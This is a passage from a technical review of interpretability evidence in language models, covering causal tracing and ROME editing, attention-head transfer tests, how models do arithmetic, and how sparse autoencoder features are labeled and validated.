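The label "stores facts" originally depended on agreement between two interventions. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced *causal tracing*, the noise-and-restore form of activation patching used in the Space Needle example. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. On average, restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token in the early to middle layers recovered the most lost probability.

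The same paper introduced the editing method ROME, which treats an MLP block's output matrix W as a lookup table. A key vector k represents the subject, and a value vector v makes the model give the new answer. ROME changes the matrix to

W′ = W + abᵀ, with a and b chosen so that W′k = v

while disturbing its other outputs as little as possible. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and they generalized best to other wordings in the middle layers. The paper took this agreement with tracing as confirmation that the MLP blocks there store facts.

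That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better in layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

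These percentages slightly exaggerate the case against tracing. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, yet it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the editing task closely resembled tracing, with the model learning to give the true answer despite noise on the subject.

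Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. Makelov and colleagues propose more specifically that an edit can work through a normally inactive pathway. They approximated ROME edits with interventions on a single direction, then removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. The interventions then had almost no effect, with every edit score below 0.001. An edit that depends on the removed part could succeed whether or not the MLP had stored the fact.

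Hase and colleagues themselves defend tracing on the grounds that it and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, and editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. If so, the tracing results can stand, but successful edits cannot confirm them. Tracing then supports only the narrower claim that certain MLP outputs carry information the answer depends on. The idea that an edit replaces a stored fact also has a problem, because Niu and colleagues found that ROME did much worse when they tested an edited fact in reverse or with synonyms.

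Editing also gave misleading support to a label for attention heads. An earlier method had selected 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B because probes on them best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a steering vector to each made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that the same kind of steering worked much less well at 16 random heads, which seems to be good evidence that the selected heads are special. But when they replaced the steering vectors with edits trained to favor true answers, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as training without any restriction to particular heads. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five were as effective on their own, although none had high probing accuracy.

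These edits change the model's output only through the chosen heads, but their strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the same layer. An edit to one head can therefore use information that the head doesn't have. This helps explain how editing random heads could work, since the edit can add a new computation instead of revealing an existing one. It also means that comparing a head with random heads can mislead if the edit suits one location better than the others.

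### Testing the same heads in four ways

Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* tests whether several kinds of evidence together can establish a component's role. The study used versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and gave them five families of problems: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of numbers (such as odd or even), dates and clock times. Quirke zeroed attention heads to find up to five in each model whose removal damaged performance on one family more than on the others. Quirke then examined what probes could read from these heads, whether restoring their activations repaired the damage, and whether inserting the activations into another prompt transferred the computation.

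Heads for clock-time problems in Qwen looked especially promising.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Necessity | Removing five heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats on time problems and by at most 0.486 on other families |
| Decodability | Probes on the Qwen head sets identified the problem family with 77 to 91% accuracy |
| Same-prompt repair | Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage |
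| Cross-prompt transfer | Activations from a time-addition prompt raised that prompt's answer by 1.209 nats in a subtraction prompt, but activations from a prompt with the same computation raised theirs by 1.338 |

A loss of 1.875 nats makes the correct answer about 6.5 times less likely, so the heads matter. The repair result adds information only about when a head matters, because restoring its activations everywhere would undo the ablation. Restoring the leading head's activations only while the model wrote its answer repaired 6% of the damage, so this head matters mainly while the model processes the question.

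The transfer test took the head's activations from a question such as what time it will be some hours *after* a given time, and inserted them into a question about some hours *before* it. If the activations carry an instruction to add, the answer should move toward the sum. The probability of the source prompt's answer did rise, but it rose at least as much when both prompts required the same computation. Answers in the wrong format also became more likely. The patch therefore seems to have transferred general information about the source prompt, not a specific instruction to add. This fits the head's position in the first layer, where its input contains little more than the individual words.

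The paper lists eight other heads or head sets. Seven also had their effect mainly while the model processed the prompt. None passed the transfer test. For example, restoring one Llama head for number properties repaired all of the damage, but the head's transfer effect was only 0.001 nats. The exception, Qwen's leading arithmetic head, mattered mainly while the model produced its answer. Even its selectivity was doubtful, because in a larger test ablating it lowered exact-match accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on other families.

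Some head could still carry a portable computation despite these failures. Quirke ran the full transfer test, with all its controls, on only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and problem family. Each family had just 25 problems, and the head transfer results lack complete confidence intervals. The method may also have missed a portable computation. In one check, inserting a known task vector into a Qwen prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0%. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, and the head transfers also had to override an explicit instruction.

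A second check used a small transformer trained on addition and subtraction. In one of three training runs, the intervention redirected 94% of answers, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs did not form a compact state to transfer, so they provided no test of the method. Quirke also tried to change the operation inside longer calculations in Qwen, such as (a + b) × c, by adding a direction that clearly distinguished addition from subtraction. The model never gave the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way, though one way the intervention barely affected the model.

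Whether a failed transfer counts against a label depends on what the label claims. The failed transfer is evidence against calling the Qwen head a "time-addition head" if the label means that the head's activation selects addition, but not if it means only that the model needs the head to process time problems.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Economists who estimate a causal effect usually state the *identification assumptions* under which their data would reveal it. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that interpretability researchers do the same when they make causal claims about circuits, features and probes. Lin and Liu examined ten prominent papers. None had a section dedicated to such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three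 more did so in part.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, with two people classifying each one. None appeared to have a dedicated section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a performance measure for the missing assumptions, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. This larger audit is weak evidence about what the papers contain, because the coders saw only abstracts and details such as the title and venue, so they could not have found a section in the main text. They also agreed only modestly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither sample can show how common the problem is across the field.

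Their proposal does not depend on the exact counts. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For the IOI circuit, they list three assumptions, each of which an experiment could challenge.

| Assumption | Result that would count against it |
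|---|---|
| The circuit includes every pathway the model uses for the task | The model still chooses the correct name after ablation of the whole circuit |
| Patching does not activate other pathways | Patching one direction has a large effect, but patching the whole component has little |
| The difference between the two names' logits captures the behavior | The difference changes substantially on prompts where the model's answer does not |

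Lin and Liu recognize that authors could fill a section on assumptions with stock phrases. Requiring authors to name a result that would count against each assumption makes this harder, because readers can then check whether anyone tested for it.

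## Arithmetic: the evidence for arithmetic heads, neurons and circuits

"Arithmetic" could mean adding two numbers, using all four basic operations, solving word problems, or recognizing that the multiplication in 6 + 2 × 5 comes first. Most studies of arithmetic components use problems with two whole numbers and a single-token answer. These studies test short calculations, and a component that matters for those may not matter for other kinds of arithmetic.

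### Where the result first appears

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) reported one of the earliest localization studies in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*. They asked GPT-J questions such as "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", replaced the output of one attention or MLP block with its output on a question with different numbers, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The blocks with the largest effects were the first MLP block at the positions of the numbers, attention blocks in the middle layers at the last position, and MLP blocks around layer 20 at the last position.

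To find out what these blocks carried, they repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that had the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping a block's output should still disturb the model if the block carries the operands, but not if it carries the result. In the original experiment, MLP blocks in the later half of the model, at the last position, accounted for 40.2% of the combined effect of all MLP blocks. With matching answers, their share fell to 4.4%. The most influential attention layers stayed much the same. Attention therefore seems to bring the operands to the last position, where later MLP blocks add information about the result. This is better evidence about function than a drop in accuracy after ablation, because the experiment can distinguish blocks that carry the operands from blocks that carry the result.

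Stolfo and colleagues also tested two comparison tasks. The later MLP blocks accounted for only 8.7% of the effect when the model had to retrieve a number from the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. For layer 19, the researchers ranked the 4,096 dimensions of the MLP block's output and compared the top 400 for each task. Arithmetic with numerals and arithmetic with number words shared half of their top dimensions. Each shared 22 to 23% with number retrieval and 9 to 10% with factual recall; chance overlap would be 9.8%. Number retrieval is a demanding comparison because the model must also read numbers and produce one. But each output dimension mixes contributions from every neuron in the block, so these figures do not show which neurons arithmetic and number retrieval share.

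The pattern was weaker for problems with three numbers, which the models mostly got wrong. Stolfo and colleagues then trained Pythia 2.8B on such problems. Its accuracy rose to about 40%, and the later MLP blocks' share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%, as one would expect if those blocks help to calculate.

### Four accounts of how models calculate

Finding the blocks that add the result does not explain how they calculate it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* examined individual neurons in the later MLP blocks of Llama3-8B and three other models. For each operation, the researchers kept the 200 neurons with the largest effects in each layer, about 1.5% of the layer. Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For example, one neuron in layer 24 activates on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68, and raises the logits of numbers in that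 range. It cannot single out 158 by itself, but it can help other neurons do so. If another neuron favored numbers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would get support from both. The researchers call this kind of collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

They sorted 91% of the selected neurons into types of heuristic and disabled one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fit the heuristic and by less on problems that did not. This supports the narrow labels, because they predicted where accuracy would fall more. The heuristics explain the model's errors less well. Problems that the model got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons, on average, than problems it got right, and the neurons' total support for the correct answer was only slightly lower.

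Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a more unified mechanism for three models, two of which *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* had also studied. They found that the models represent a number a approximately as a helix:

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Here C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. The first term grows with the number, while the others repeat. The terms with T = 10, for instance, are the same for 7, 17 and 27, so they encode the last digit. Patching the fitted helix into GPT-J raised the correct sum's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching in the real activation. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. The helix also did better than the summary on subtraction, but worse on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and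 solving x − a = 0. The helix is therefore a better description of how models represent numbers for addition and subtraction than for arithmetic in general.

The proposed algorithm resembles the one that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for a and b to the last position, MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and later blocks convert that helix into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark classified the 20 most important heads by what they carry. Eleven mainly move the operands, five pass on the finished sum, and four do some of both. Only the four mixed heads could help compute the sum, and the MLP blocks appear to do most of the computation. "Arithmetic head" would therefore be a misleading name for most of these heads, even though they all matter for addition.

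Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP blocks combine the two helices by multiplying sines and cosines, but they could not isolate this computation, which is the most important step in their account. The helix for a + b also had less influence on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes two parallel paths for addition in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates the rough size of the sum and the other finds its last digit. For 36 + 59, a feature that acts like an entry in a lookup table responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimating path narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, 95 is the only one that ends in 5.

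Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue that models have a separate group of neurons for every digit of the answer. They selected neurons whose activations best distinguished problems with different digits in a given position. On this account, a model solves 347 + 231 as follows:

1. Attention heads bring information about both numbers to the last position.
2. The units neurons use 7 and 1 to produce an 8, the tens neurons use 4 and 3 to produce a 7, and the hundreds neurons use 3 and 2 to produce a 5. All three groups work in parallel.
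3. Their outputs together favor the token "578".

Patching can test this account. Suppose a researcher runs the model on 261 + 512 = 773 and copies only the units neurons' activations into the run on 347 + 231. If the account is right, the answer should change from 578 to 573, rather than to 773, as it would if those neurons carried the whole sum. In Llama 3 8B, interventions of this kind produced the predicted answer in 51% of trials for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. These rates may be slightly inflated, because they come from the selection threshold that worked best for each group.

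The digit groups are also large. In Llama 3 8B, they together contained about 60% of the neurons in each layer studied, so finding them does not locate addition in a small part of the model. The groups also do not explain carrying. When Baeumel and colleagues patched in units neurons from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the model shifted mainly toward 572 and much less toward 582, so the carry must come from somewhere else.

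These accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 could be a heuristic neuron, belong to a units group, and read the T = 10 part of a helix. Baeumel and colleagues looked informally at the top neurons in each group and found heuristics that matched the group's digit, such as a units neuron that responds to even results and a hundreds neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999. The narrow labels on these neurons could be correct whichever account of their organization is right.

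The accounts also draw on different samples of arithmetic.

| Source | Problems | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | Four operations, written as questions; some problems with three numbers | GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and a version of it trained on arithmetic |
| *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* | Four operations in symbols | Llama3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Addition of numbers from 0 to 99; brief tests of other tasks | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B |
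| *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | Addition | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Baeumel and colleagues | Three-digit addition and subtraction, mostly without carrying | Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B |

The mechanism can depend heavily on the model. Gemma 2, for example, splits numbers into digits and writes the answer one digit at a time. Baeumel and colleagues found that when Gemma 2 was about to write the first digit, there was a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit but none for the units digit.

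### Whether addition and subtraction use the same neurons

If "arithmetic neuron" is a good label, a neuron that matters for addition should usually matter for subtraction too. Baeumel and colleagues compared the top 100 neurons per layer for the two operations in Llama 3 8B. The overlap was 19% for the units digit, 9.2% for the tens and 19.8% for the hundreds. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so two random sets of 100 would share less than 1% on average. The overlap is therefore far above chance, but most of the top neurons for one operation are not among the top neurons for the other.

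*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* found more sharing. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the other 55% also mattered for at least one of the other three operations. That figure is not directly comparable with the one from Baeumel and colleagues, which covers a single pair of operations. Baeumel and colleagues also selected neurons by how well their activations distinguished digits, while the earlier study measured how much each neuron affected the answer.

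Training can encourage a model to reuse one circuit for more than one operation. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, copied an addition circuit from a small model into a new one, then trained the new model mostly on subtraction. The new model used the inserted circuit for both addition and subtraction. In ordinary language models, where nobody inserts a circuit in advance, it is safer to label a neuron with the specific operation than with "arithmetic".

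### Symbols, word problems and code

A label also needs to hold when the same calculation appears in a different form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* by giving three Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters identical calculations written as symbols, short word problems and Python code. For each format and operation, they used 100 problems that the model answered correctly to rank the neurons in the later layers. They first screened neurons with a gradient-based approximation, then patched the top 2,000 in each layer one at a time.

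The three rankings overlapped most when the researchers kept only the top 50 to 100 or so neurons per layer, and the overlap declined as they added more. They tested the neurons common to all three formats in two ways. In the *keep-only* test, they replaced all the other neurons in the later MLP blocks with their average activations. Llama-3-8B came close to its normal performance on addition and subtraction when the shared set was drawn from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Multiplication and division recovered more gradually. In the *knockout* test, they replaced only the shared neurons, and performance fell quickly. Replacing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

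These results support the claim that the shared neurons are both necessary and sufficient, but only within the later MLP blocks. The keep-only test left all attention heads and every layer before layer 16 intact, so the shared neurons are enough to finish a calculation once the rest of the model has processed the problem and supplied the operands. They probably do more than pass on a finished answer, because a probe could not decode the answer with more than 50% accuracy until layer 19.

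The performance measure was also lenient. It divides the correct answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, then rescales the result so that the intact model scores 1 and a fully ablated model scores 0. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has 20, the model gives the wrong answer but the ratio is still 0.95. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* used the same ratio when it reported that a circuit accounted for 96% of Llama3-8B's performance.

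Naganna and colleagues also studied calculations that a model got right when they were written as code or a word problem but wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from different circuits.

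The experiment shows that the model can read an answer from the same neurons in different formats, but it is weaker evidence about why the model failed. The successful run had the same operands, so its later neurons already carried information about the correct answer. Copying their activations would correct the output even if the error had started earlier, for example with an attention head that delivered the wrong number. Naganna and colleagues did not test whether the same heads deliver operands in every format. They cite a 2025 study in which a small set of attention connections that worked for direct arithmetic failed on word problems and code. A label such as "operand-moving head" may therefore need to specify the format.

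The neurons' more detailed labels were less stable than their importance. In Llama-3-8B, an average of only 30.6% of the shared neurons for each of the four operations matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average Jaccard index of 0.64 across the three sets of labels. The study did not include tasks without calculation, so it cannot rule out that some of these neurons help the model produce any number, including one it only copies.

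### Arithmetic and language

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, provide the broadest discriminant test. They built ten tasks, each with 500 pairs of prompts, and found circuits for them in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. Two tasks required calculation, one with numerals and one with number words. Two others only required converting an expression such as 2 × 12 + 3 into words, or back. Another required identifying which part of an expression to calculate first. The rest were word problems, a task about sentence structure, and tests of subject-verb agreement, gendered pronouns and word categories.

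Their circuits consist of *edges*, or connections between components. For each task, they used the attribution method EAP-IG to select the 2.5% of edges with the largest estimated effects. They then measured how well each circuit could support every task. To test the calculation circuit on subject-verb agreement, for instance, they ran the model on "The keys on the cabinet" but replaced the signal on every edge outside the circuit with its value from "The key on the cabinet". The resulting faithfulness score is

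F = (score with the circuit − score on the altered prompt) / (score on the original prompt − score on the altered prompt)

A score of 1 means the circuit fully preserves the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it preserves none of it. The table gives some of the scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Circuit | Calculate, numerals | Calculate, number words | Spell out an expression | Parse an expression | Subject-verb agreement |
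|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate, numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Calculate, number words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Spell out an expression | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Parse an expression | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | −0.06 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 1.13 |

The two calculation circuits are nearly interchangeable, so the result does not depend on whether the problem uses numerals or number words. Their edges also overlap more than those of most other task pairs. This is good convergent evidence across formats, although all the circuits come from a single attribution method.

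The calculation circuits were almost useless for the three purely linguistic tasks, where their scores with numerals ranged from −0.01 to 0.07. The separation is less clear in the other direction. The circuits for those linguistic tasks scored 0.23 to 0.29 on calculation with numerals, 38 to 48% of the calculation circuit's own score. In Gemma 2 2B, however, they scored only 0.02 to 0.09, against 0.41 for its own calculation circuit. Kisako and colleagues describe the circuits as largely dissociated, which seems fair if it does not imply complete separation in every model.

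Spelling out an expression is the closest comparison because it uses the same numbers and symbols but requires no calculation. The calculation circuit for numerals scored only 0.40 on spelling, compared with 0.98 for the spelling circuit. But the spelling circuit scored 0.48 on calculation, which is 80% of the calculation circuit's score. Kisako and colleagues suggest that spelling needs fewer edges, so a spelling circuit of fixed size includes some it does not need. In support of this, transfer from the spelling circuits fell when they used the smallest circuit for each task that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. Some of the remaining overlap may reflect a real shared step, since both tasks require the model to read the numbers.

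The main scores count only the first token of each answer. For spelling out 2 × 12 + 3 in words, that token is "two", so the model only has to convert the first number. When Kisako and colleagues scored complete answers in Qwen3-8B, the circuit for calculating with number words did worse at spelling out expressions, which makes the two abilities look more distinct.

The circuit for parsing expressions fits neither group. The calculation circuit scored 0.36 on parsing, hardly better than the 0.35 of the circuit for gendered pronouns, although a person would normally need to work out the order of operations before calculating 6 + 2 × 5. The parsing circuit did no better on calculation than the circuit for subject-verb agreement, and it scored only 0.14 on the similar task of finding the structure of a sentence. Kisako and colleagues speculate that models may process several terms at once, perhaps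 with heuristics, instead of parsing the expression first. Alternatively, a question about the order of operations may require explicit knowledge that the model does not use when it calculates.

The five models answered only 11 to 37% of the word problems correctly, so we can learn little from the circuits about how a model solves one. The low accuracy also makes it hard to interpret the calculation circuit's score of 0.80 on word problems in Qwen3-8B, which might otherwise suggest that they require mostly calculation.

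### How circuits can be both separate and unspecific

Kisako and colleagues found that arithmetic circuits are largely separate from language circuits, whereas *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are mostly not specific to their tasks. The two findings concern different units and interventions, so they do not necessarily conflict.

Two circuits can contain the same components and still share no edges. Gemma 2 2B, which both studies examined, has 26 MLP blocks. Even counting only one connection from each block to each later block, there are 325 possible connections. Two tasks could each use all 26 blocks and 50 of these connections without having any connections in common. Ablating one task's blocks would then damage the other task, even though their circuits shared no edges.

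Removing a circuit and keeping only that circuit can suggest different conclusions about how specific it is, even when the units are the same and both results are correct for the same model. Suppose every task needs a general-purpose component G, addition also needs a component A, and grammar also needs a component B. The addition circuit is then G and A, and the grammar circuit is G and B. Removing the addition circuit, the test Li and Subramani used, also disables grammar because it removes G, so the circuit looks unspecific. Kisako and colleagues used the second test. Keeping only the addition circuit preserves addition but not grammar, because B is missing, so the circuits look separate.

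The replacement values widen the difference. Li and Subramani set components to zero in their main experiments, which destroys any general processing that passes through them. Kisako and colleagues replaced them with signals from a similar prompt for the same task. These signals still carry general information, such as the fact that the prompt is an arithmetic problem, and differ mainly in the details that determine the answer. A component that does the same thing on both prompts has little effect on the faithfulness score, so this kind of test tends to miss processing that the two prompts share.

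Circuit size may also contribute. Kisako and colleagues kept 2.5% of edges, while Li and Subramani's main results use the top 10% of components for each prompt. Larger circuits can include more of the components that many tasks need, and addition looked more specific in Li and Subramani's smallest circuits. But the two percentages are not directly comparable, because 2.5% of a model's edges could involve most of its components. Kisako and colleagues found the same broad separation when they kept 5% of edges.

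The attribution method probably does not explain the disagreement, because EAP-IG, which Kisako and colleagues used, gave the less specific circuits in Li and Subramani's study. Addition was also their main exception among circuits of heads and MLP blocks, so the studies disagree less about arithmetic than about tasks in general.

The keep-only results do not show whether removing a model's ability to calculate would harm its grammar. One could test this directly by ablating the arithmetic edges that Kisako and colleagues found and measuring accuracy on the linguistic tasks.

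### The narrowest label that fits

The evidence supports the label "operand-moving head" rather than "arithmetic head" for most of the attention heads in these studies. This evidence includes the heads' attention patterns, what they write to the last position, and the finding that attention carries the operands while later MLP blocks add the result. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* also found no clear evidence that copying a head's activations into another prompt transfers an instruction to add or subtract.

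The best-supported label for arithmetic neurons is "neurons in the later MLP blocks that promote the results of short whole-number calculations". The evidence is strongest for addition and subtraction in Llama 3 8B, at the position just before a single-token answer, where it covers calculations written as symbols, simple word problems and code. A label for a particular neuron should also name the operation, because many neurons matter for only some operations.

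Even this label may be slightly too broad. The study that tested several formats did not check whether the same neurons help the model copy a number, and the 2023 comparison with number retrieval measured output dimensions instead of neurons. If disabling the neurons impaired copying as much as calculation, "number-promoting neurons" would be a better name.

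## Labels on sparse autoencoder features

Researchers found arithmetic heads and neurons by starting with a task and looking for components that mattered for it. With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), they usually start with the features instead. Training an SAE produces thousands of features, and a language model then labels them. A feature can therefore get a label before anyone has shown that the model being studied uses it for anything.

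### How a feature gets its name

An SAE takes an activation h from a language model, such as the residual stream at one position, and approximates it as a weighted sum of directions:

ĥ = b + Σ z_i d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, z_i is how active the feature is (zero or more), and b is a constant vector. One set of weights, the *encoder*, computes the activities from h, and another, the *decoder*, holds the directions. Training adjusts both to minimize

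‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term in a sparse autoencoder's training loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalizes feature activations, so only a few features are active on any one input. Some newer designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations. Neither version rewards features for matching human concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone also cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together.

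Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure to label and score features:

1. Collect up to 15 texts on which the feature is most active.
2. Ask a language model to write a short description of what they have in common, such as "math expressions".
3. Assemble 100 test texts, 50 on which the feature is active and 50 random ones on which it is not.
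4. Ask a separate copy of the language model to predict from the description alone which texts activate the feature. The score is the share it gets right, so guessing gives about 0.5.

A description can also be scored by *fuzzing*, in which the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly used this method. In *simulation*, an older method that takes more compute, the judge predicts how active the feature is, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the real values.

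### What the top examples leave out

Every text in step 1 activated the feature, so these texts can provide evidence for a label's *precision*, the share of the feature's activations that fit the label. They provide almost no evidence about its *recall*, the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature.

Suppose a feature has the label "mentions of fruit", and a researcher has checked 10,000 sentences by hand. The numbers are invented.

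| | Mentions fruit | Does not mention fruit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Feature inactive | 105 | 9,795 | 9,900 |

Precision is 95% (95/100), but recall is only 47.5% (95/200). The score barely reflects the low recall. On average, 47.5 of the 50 activating test sentences mention fruit, so a judge who follows the label gets those right. Only 1.1% of the inactive sentences mention fruit, so the judge wrongly predicts activity on an average of about 0.5 of the 50 chosen at random. The expected score is (47.5 + 49.5)/100 = 0.97. It would be 0.975 without the 105 fruit sentences on which the feature is inactive.

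Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that a feature active on 0.01% of tokens may never be active in test texts drawn entirely at random, in which case those texts cannot test the feature's label.

Recall is also hard to estimate because most labels fit very few texts. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a bound on the error of such estimates. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

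√(ln 40 / 2n)

For recall, n is the number of examples that fit the label, and for precision, n is the number on which the component is active. If 10 of 10,000 examples fit the label and the component is active on 500 of the 10,000, the bound is 0.43 for recall and 0.06 for precision.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this shortage by generating new examples. They showed a language model 15 texts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured how many of these also activated the feature. Of the features they tested in an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had label scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of these were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of a sample of the texts that failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the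 originals, compared with 83% for texts that did activate it.

By this measure, 94% of the well-labeled features scored above one half, a reasonably good result. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four fifths of their sample, because those features were too rare or stopped responding when the texts were shortened to a few words around the activating token. They also found lower average recall in larger SAEs.

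An average label score can also mislead because a good average may not apply to the features that matter most in an explanation of the model. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. The ten most frequently active features supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activity on an input. The features that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more likely to have near-duplicates.

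### Absorption

Some cases are missed because a more specific feature is active instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for features that detect a word's first letter, because they could check the right answer for every word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81. But it was inactive on the word "short", where feature 1085, which is specific to that word, was active instead.

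The SAE's training objective encourages a feature to stay inactive on some inputs that fit its label. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and "this word is *short*" by a perpendicular direction w, each of length 1. On the word "short", the activation contains s + w. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs both to be active, for a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the "short" feature instead points along s + w, it can reconstruct the activation equally well by itself with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favors the second solution, in which the S feature is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this *feature absorption*. In a toy experiment with four known features, the SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it absorbed the more general feature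 into the more specific one.

Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the real model's ability to name the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when the part of the feature's direction that matched a probe for "starts with S" was removed first. The model therefore still used the first-letter information, but through a feature with a different label.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Making an SAE less sparse did not solve the problem, because the first-letter features then tended to gain recall but lose precision. In Messick's terms, a feature with absorbed cases underrepresents its construct. Researchers could find these gaps because they had a complete list of words starting with S. Gaps in a deception feature would be harder to find, because nobody has a complete list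 of deceptive statements.

### Whether the same features come back

A feature should reappear when researchers train the sparse autoencoder (SAE) again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted two matched features as shared if their encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder vectors did too. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

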